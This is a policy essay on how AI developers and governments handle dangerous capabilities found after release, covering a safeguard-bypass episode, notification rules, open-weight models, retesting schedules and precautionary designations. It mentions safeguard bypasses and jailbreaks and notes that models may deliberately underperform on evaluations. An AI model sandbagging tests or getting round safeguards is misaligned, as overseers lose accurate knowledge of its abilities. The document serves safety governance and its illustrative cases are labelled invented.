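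The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after nearly three weeks offline. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The Commerce Department can restore the controls if the company breaks these commitments. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It admits that the filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often, which is roughly the drawback Moussouris had predicted.

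### Was it a late-found ability?

None of the accounts of Amazon's discovery describes a late-found ability. Anthropic already knew what the underlying model could do with fewer safeguards, and described Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. The officials say Amazon found a serious safeguard bypass, Anthropic says the bypass was minor and reached only routine defensive work, and Moussouris says there was no bypass. The discovery would count as a late-found ability only if Amazon had gotten Fable 5 to do something Anthropic hadn't seen even with the safeguards removed.

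The difference between a late-found ability and a new bypass of safeguards also matters in EU law. A late-found ability can be a reason to change a model's classification. A new bypass doesn't affect the classification, because the European Commission doesn't accept a provider's safeguards as grounds for exempting a highly capable model from the rules on systemic risk.

Anthropic also wrote its new commitments with bypasses in mind. It promised to notify the government of "significant jailbreaks or misuse patterns", to let officials test the safeguards it builds in response, and to take part in the clearinghouse. It also opened a programme for researchers to submit cyber jailbreaks. If the laboratory in the invented case had been testing an Anthropic model, it would have broken no safeguard and misused nothing. Read literally, neither the promise to notify the government nor the agreement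 to report malicious activity would cover its 58% result. Anthropic might well report such a result anyway, and it has promised the government more access for testing before release, but a commitment to report newly found abilities would remove doubt about whether such results are covered.

Even so, a report of a late-found ability could easily reach the government the way Amazon's did. The state laws didn't require Amazon or Anthropic to report a bypass that had harmed nobody. The government learned of the bypass within two days of release because an executive happened to be on the phone. It acted about a day later, well before anyone had published a comparison with weaker models. That comparison probably didn't need two weeks, since it meant giving the same code to a few other models.

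A rule could therefore require quick notice while leaving some time before the authority acts. The authority would pass the finder's evidence to the developer and allow it, say, 72 hours to respond, unless somebody was already using the method to cause harm. This would also make finders less reluctant to report, because a finder that expects its report to shut down a model it depends on has a strong reason to keep the result to itself. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, and Herrera and Nolan describe employees joking that their company had "snitched" while others regretted never having used Fable 5.

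### Open-weight models

If the invented model were open-weight, its developer could report the September result but do little else. The developer could take the weights off its own site and ask other sites to delete their copies, but everyone who had already downloaded the model could go on using it. The developer would also have no logs of who had tried the July scaffold.

The main argument for putting the duty on the developer, that it controls the model, is therefore much weaker. The laboratory has the same weights and doesn't risk losing access to them. The developer still has its test history, which helps explain the mistake but doesn't help contain the danger. The laboratory has little reason to wait for the developer before telling the authority, especially if the developer is abroad or has gone out of business.

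Under the EU AI Act, the developer is still expected to notify. The Act exempts some free and open-source models from part of its paperwork, but the European Commission confirms that models with systemic risk don't qualify. A developer of such a model based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU whom the authority can contact.

An early report can still help people outside the company prepare. Goemans and colleagues describe defences that don't depend on the model, such as a requirement in the US government's AI Action Plan that federally funded researchers buy synthetic DNA from companies with robust screening. They also consider having cloud companies watch for misuse on rented computers, but doubt that this would be legally or commercially workable on the scale needed. It also wouldn't catch attackers who own their hardware.

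Deciding when to tell the public is harder. The developer of a closed model can block the method before announcing it, but the developer of an open-weight model can't block it in copies people have already downloaded. For a cyber ability, the authority could wait until the owners of important systems have had time to fix them. A biological ability may have no equivalent fix, so the authority might announce that the ability exists but keep the method secret, although attackers would still learn that the model is worth another try.

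Somebody might also fine-tune the model until it scores 58% without a scaffold and upload the altered copy. That person has some control, because they can take the copy down, but they have no duty under the one-third rule. Lawmakers could require anyone who knowingly publishes weights above a stated threshold to notify the authority first. The duty would apply only to publishing, so researchers could still test and fine-tune privately without triggering it.

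### When the government is the finder

A government can find abilities that nobody else can, because it can combine a model with classified data or with software flaws it has kept secret. The ordinary duty to notify the government achieves nothing in that case, since the government already knows and the developer needs to be told.

American policy lets officials decide whether to tell a developer what they find. The June executive order directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and to share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The NSA director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer might therefore learn that its model had passed a threshold but not what the threshold was, or might never hear the result.

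For years the NSA kept secret a flaw in Microsoft Windows that it used to break into foreign computers, and it warned Microsoft only after learning that somebody had stolen its tools. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, but many organisations still hadn't installed it in May, when criminals used the stolen method in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across Britain. The United States has a formal procedure in which several agencies decide whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it for their own use. Officials could use a similar procedure for the abilities of AI models.

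How easily somebody else could get the same result would matter most. Suppose an intelligence agency had scored 58% on 3 September with the public July scaffold and told nobody. Any criminal could have done the same, and a notification clock that depended on the developer's knowledge would never have started. The agency would have little to gain from silence and should warn the developer at once. If the agency had needed a classified collection of software flaws to reach 58%, few others could repeat the result, and the case for waiting would be stronger unless somebody stole the collection.

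The agency could warn the developer without revealing its secrets. The score, the date, the model version and a general description of the method would be enough for the developer to start its own tests, and staff with security clearance could see the rest. Anthropic says it received less than that on 12 June, although the government was not protecting a discovery of its own.

Officials who want to delay notification should need approval from someone outside their agency. The approval should last for a fixed period and include a written record of when the government first knew about the ability. Otherwise, a regulator could later accuse the developer of missing an ability that another part of the same government had been using for months.

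## Can developers allow for later elicitation in advance?

The hypothetical developer couldn't have known in February that a better scaffold would appear in July, but it could have planned for the possibility. OpenAI's safety policy treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what users will get from a model, because scaffolds and other methods keep improving. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares twelve companies' policies, quotes that passage.

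A developer that accepts this can act at a score below the danger level, or retest its released models on a schedule. It can treat a threshold as reached while that is still uncertain, or test the way a well-equipped attacker would. It can also watch for newly published elicitation methods.

### Leaving a safety margin

With a safety margin of M points, the developer acts when s(m, e₁) ≥ θ − M, where e₁ is the effort in its own test. The invented model scored 31% against a threshold of 50%, so the developer would have needed a margin of at least 19 points to act. Later elicitation raised the score by 27 points, but the margin didn't need to cover the 8 points above the threshold.

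That calculation relies on hindsight. In February the developer would have had to set M by guessing how much later elicitation could add. If it had guessed 15 points, it would have acted only at 35% and still released the model. If it had guessed 20, it would have acted at 30%, which the model exceeded by one point.

A larger margin catches more models but also causes more false alarms, in which the developer acts on a model that nobody ever gets over the threshold. Suppose the developer has recorded, for twelve models, the first test score and the best score anyone got in the following year. The invented pairs are 8→14, 12→20, 17→26, 21→33, 24→38, 26→52, 29→41, 31→58, 34→44, 38→47, 42→55 and 46→60. Four of the models later crossed 50%.

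| Margin | Developer acts at | Later crossings caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% | 0 of 4 | 0 |
| 10 points | 40% | 2 of 4 | 0 |
| 15 points | 35% | 2 of 4 | 1 |
| 19 points | 31% | 3 of 4 | 2 |
| 27 points | 23% | 4 of 4 | 4 |

Catching the fourth crossing doubles the number of false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the developer does after an alarm. Four needless delays to a release would be very expensive, but the developer could run a bigger test instead. In the invented case, that test could have been the February set-up with sixty times as many tokens, which scores 52% at $300 a task. Running it on 100 tasks would cost $30,000 per model, or $150,000 for all five models that a 19-point margin picks out. A model that stayed below 50% on the bigger test could still pass 50% later, but the developer would have better grounds for releasing it.

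Later gains tend to be larger when the first test was poor, as they were on SWE-bench, so using the same margin for every test will make it too small for some models and too large for others. A developer also cannot subtract 19 points from a threshold such as "meaningful" help for a novice, because that threshold is not a numerical score.

Anthropic once tried to express its margin in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs how it handles catastrophic risks, included a sixfold buffer. In October 2024 the company admitted that it hadn't designed its tests in one domain to establish that buffer. According to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026), the company couldn't predict a buffer with confidence using its existing techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough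 predictions. It thought the risk was minimal at the time but expected it might need proper predictions later.

### Testing again on a schedule

A developer that can't predict later gains can measure them as they arrive. Under version 2.2 of its policy, which took effect in May 2025, Anthropic had to assess a model fully if it was "notably more capable" than the last model to have a full assessment. METR quotes two ways for a model to qualify:

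- it performed better on automated tests in dangerous fields, by an amount equivalent to at least four times the effective compute, or
- six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated.

Anthropic measured the six months in calendar time because it had no way to measure how much the new methods added. The rule covered new models and, "as needed", existing ones.

In the invented case, a re-test six months after the February test would have fallen on 15 August. The July scaffold had been public for 26 days by then, so a re-test that used it would have found the ability 19 days before the laboratory did. This timing was partly luck, because if the scaffold had come out on 16 August, the schedule would not have required the company to try it until the following February. When tests are T months apart and methods appear at random times, a new method goes untested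 for T/2 months on average and T at most. Testing every three months would halve the average delay, but in this case the re-test would still have found the ability on 15 August.

Testing more often may also make each test less thorough. Anthropic first set an interval of three months, and in the policy's first year it overran by three days while its teams improved their elicitation. It then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The same review found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques such as step-by-step prompting and choosing the best of several answers. A rushed re-test with those omissions could repeat February's underestimate, and the developer would then be more confident in the wrong result because two tests had agreed.

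The rule also had a gap, because it compared each model with the last one fully assessed, which could be a newer model. If the invented developer had fully assessed a successor in June, the six months would arguably have restarted, and the older model might not have been re-tested until December.

Anthropic dropped this rule when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, instead requires a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers every model the company offers to the public, gives test results and other evidence for each, and discusses whether any threshold has been crossed. Between reports, Anthropic publishes an extra analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from automated research or from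 the model's own misaligned behaviour. The policy does not require an extra analysis when an outsider builds a scaffold that makes an old model more dangerous.

The new policy has advantages over the old one. Anthropic must assess all its public models together at least twice a year, and assessing a newer model doesn't postpone the next report. Anthropic also promises significant effort to investigate the case for risk, but the policy sets no point at which it must retest an old model with new methods. A developer in the invented case could publish an August report covering its model that still relied on the 31% from February. The EU Code is stricter for its signatories, because the regular update for their most capable models must draw on a full new risk assessment.

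### What other companies' policies require

The next table applies several companies' rules to the invented case. The rules' wording is as METR quoted it in December 2025, except for the 2026 Anthropic policy.

| Policy | What leads to a new assessment of a released model | Would the July scaffold do so? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Six months of new elicitation methods, or growth equal to four times the effective compute | Yes, by 15 August |
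| Anthropic, version 3.4 | A report on all public models every three to six months | Only if the company chose to re-test for the report |
| OpenAI, version 2 | A new or updated deployment, such as allowing fine-tuning or releasing the weights | No |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | A later version of the model with meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance | Probably not |
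| Naver | Every three months, or sooner if performance has grown sixfold | Not for cyber abilities |

OpenAI's rule is triggered by OpenAI's own actions, so it doesn't cover a scaffold built by another group. Google DeepMind gives a broader reason for its rule, that a material change in capabilities may undermine the case for accepting a model's risks. That reason applies equally to a new scaffold, but the rule refers to versions of the model. The rule also stops applying once the company deploys a more capable model, even if customers still use the old one. Naver, a South Korean company, has a fixed schedule like Anthropic's old one, but it applies to the risk of losing control of an AI system.

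OpenAI's rule may change. The published version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the framework. OpenAI's *Safety* page listed no new version among its posts from 7 October to 9 November. On 18 November the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its protections at each stage, from isolated environments during research to safeguards against misuse after release. A duty to re-test old models when methods improve would fit into the post-release stage.

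### Treating a threshold as reached while in doubt

Under a precautionary designation, the developer applies the safeguards for the higher level if it can't show that a model is below the threshold, even without proof that the model has reached it.

OpenAI did this in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a product that could browse the web and operate a computer for its user. It applied the safeguards for its "High" level in biology, which it defines as the ability to meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

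OpenAI did the same with GPT-6 Astra before releasing it, this time for the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. On 6 August 2026, after several days of tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it "cannot rule out" this level of ability. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced this the next day. The company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began to monitor every use of the model as an agent, including during training.

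OpenAI then gathered more evidence and designated Astra as Critical on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. The stricter rules had by then been public for 25 days. If the later tests had shown that Astra was below the threshold, OpenAI would have lost some weeks of unrestricted work and had to run extra monitoring, which Constantin reports adds about 20% in computing overhead. If OpenAI had waited for proof, staff would have worked with a Critical model under weaker security for most of August.

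In the invented case, once the laboratory reported a repeated result of 58% on 10 September, the developer could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. A designation that day would have put the safeguards in place 21 days before the formal determination of 1 October. The developer might have had grounds for doubt as early as February. A few runs at different token budgets would have suggested that the score, which rose by about 3.6 points with each doubling of the budget, would reach 50% at about $200 a task, which an attacker with $500 could easily afford.

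OpenAI made both designations before or at release, so neither shows whether a company would make one for a product that customers already depend on, when the safeguards might block some of the work they pay for.

The bigger difficulty is that no test can rule out an ability, so on a literal reading every model qualifies. A company has to specify whose elicitation efforts it is considering, over what period, and how confident it needs to be. Without such a standard, it can decide case by case whether its doubts count, and it has most reason to dismiss them when the safeguards are expensive.

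Anthropic faced this problem in February 2026 with its threshold for automating AI research. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the threshold, but conceded that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it liked. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, as it had promised for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This is a sensible way to handle doubt when the safeguard is a written analysis, because the company can write it without first settling whether the model has crossed the threshold, but it is less useful when the safeguard restricts customers.

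A precautionary designation also affects the notification clock, because it is dated evidence of what the developer suspected. A company that wrote "cannot rule out" on 7 August couldn't plausibly claim that it first suspected the danger in September. But a rule that starts the clock at the developer's "determination" might not count the designation, since it isn't a finding that the model has reached the threshold. If the designation started the full clock, companies would have a reason to delay it. A regulator could instead ask for a short notice of the doubt, followed by a finding, much as the nuclear rules allow an interim report.

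### Testing as a strong attacker would

A developer can also make its first test more thorough, so that later elicitation is less likely to reveal abilities the test missed. Seven of the twelve policies in METR's comparison include a commitment to serious elicitation. OpenAI's policy calls for the highest system settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best scaffolds available, with fine-tuning if the company plans to release the weights. Microsoft's policy scales the effort to the resources of the attackers the company is considering. Amazon promises tests that determine the "outer bounds" of a model's dangerous abilities, but no test can do that.

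OpenAI went furthest in August 2025, before it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b. Anyone who downloaded the model would be able to fine-tune it, so OpenAI's researchers tried to build the most dangerous versions first, a method they called malicious fine-tuning. They used reinforcement learning in two fields:

- For biology, they collected tasks related to creating a threat and trained the model on them while it could browse the web.
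- For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag tasks in a programming environment where it could act as an agent.

These versions performed worse overall than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its High level in both fields. In biology, they went at most slightly beyond what other open-weight models could do. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

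This is much stronger evidence than a test of the unmodified model. Few outsiders could match OpenAI's experience with reinforcement learning, so its failure to reach the High level suggests that most attackers would have failed too, at least in 2025. But the conclusion depends on the earlier judgement about o3, which also rested on tests. It also covers only the methods of August 2025, while the weights will remain available as long as people keep copies.

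*When does capability elicitation bound risk*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explains when such a failure is reassuring. Suppose a developer employs 100 full-time contractors to attack its model. They probably outnumber the lone terrorists who might misuse it, and each is likely to be more skilled. When somebody publishes a better scaffold, the contractors can read about it as easily as the terrorists can. So if they repeat their tests as methods improve, they should remain at least as good as the terrorists at drawing out dangerous abilities. The comparison depends on labour and skill, so it would be much less reassuring about a state's intelligence service.

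To account for changes after release, Redwood divides that time into short periods in which the available methods stay roughly the same. The developer tests the model at the start of each period, under conditions a little more favourable to the attacker than the real ones, and restricts the model if the test reveals a dangerous ability. This works only if the weights are secure on the developer's own servers. For an open-weight model, the single test before release would have to cover every later improvement, and Redwood doubts that any developer can assemble testers who represent the whole machine-learning research community.

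Good testers can also underestimate a model, which might deliberately underperform or imitate how people work when another approach would suit it better. On RE-Bench, a test of research engineering, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human experts did. A developer that fine-tunes a model on human demonstrations may therefore miss its best strategies, which others may find after release.

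In the invented case, the larger token budget would have put the model over 50% in February, although attackers spending $20 a task could not reach that level until the July scaffold. Extra tokens can thus roughly substitute for methods that nobody has invented yet. The 52% result would still have been 6 points too low, and it would have overstated what those attackers could do in February. Testing well above attackers' present budget may be too cautious for a closed model, but the developer of an open-weight model has good reason to do it because it can't recall the weights after release.

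### Watching for new methods

Scheduled tests leave gaps of months, and a developer could close some of them by testing whenever a promising elicitation method appears. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers monitor public leaderboards for AI agents, such as SWE-bench and Cybench, and GitHub, research papers and social media. They also suggest working with outside organisations to see how people use the models, and sharing intelligence about attackers.

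Most new scaffolds add little, so the developer needs a way to choose which to try. It might test any method that comes with working code, costs less than $20 a task and raises a similar model's score on a public cyber test by at least 10 points. If the July scaffold met those conditions and the developer allowed itself fourteen days, the developer would have had its own result by 3 August, a month before the laboratory.

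Watching public sources won't reveal a method that criminals or a government keep to themselves. Leaderboards cover programming and other tasks that a computer can score, so they give much less warning about biology. In both cases, the developer still needs margins and strong testing before release.

A developer's lawyers might object that watching creates evidence against the developer. If the log shows that an employee saved the scaffold on 21 July, the developer can't later claim never to have heard of it. But seeing a scaffold isn't the same as knowing that it takes a particular model over 50%, so the log would matter mainly under the broader version of constructive knowledge, which includes what the developer would have found by testing. Under that version, the log would make a long delay harder to excuse.

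Companies might respond by not looking. A developer with no log could say in September that it hadn't noticed the scaffold, while a more careful rival would have to explain why it had seen the scaffold and not tested it. The EU Code reduces the advantage of not looking for companies that have signed it, since they must monitor their models after release. Elsewhere, a regulator could remove that advantage by judging both developers by what was publicly available and prominent at the time, whether or not they recorded it.

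A developer that did look would still need protection from hindsight. If it logged 400 new methods in July and tested the 12 that seemed most promising, someone could later point to another it should have tested. A fair rule might let developers publish their selection criteria in advance and give them 30 days to test any method that meets them. If a method met reasonable criteria, the developer would be treated as knowing what the test would have shown once the 30 days were up, whether or not it ran the test. Otherwise, its knowledge would date from an actual result. In the invented case, the 30 days end on 19 August.
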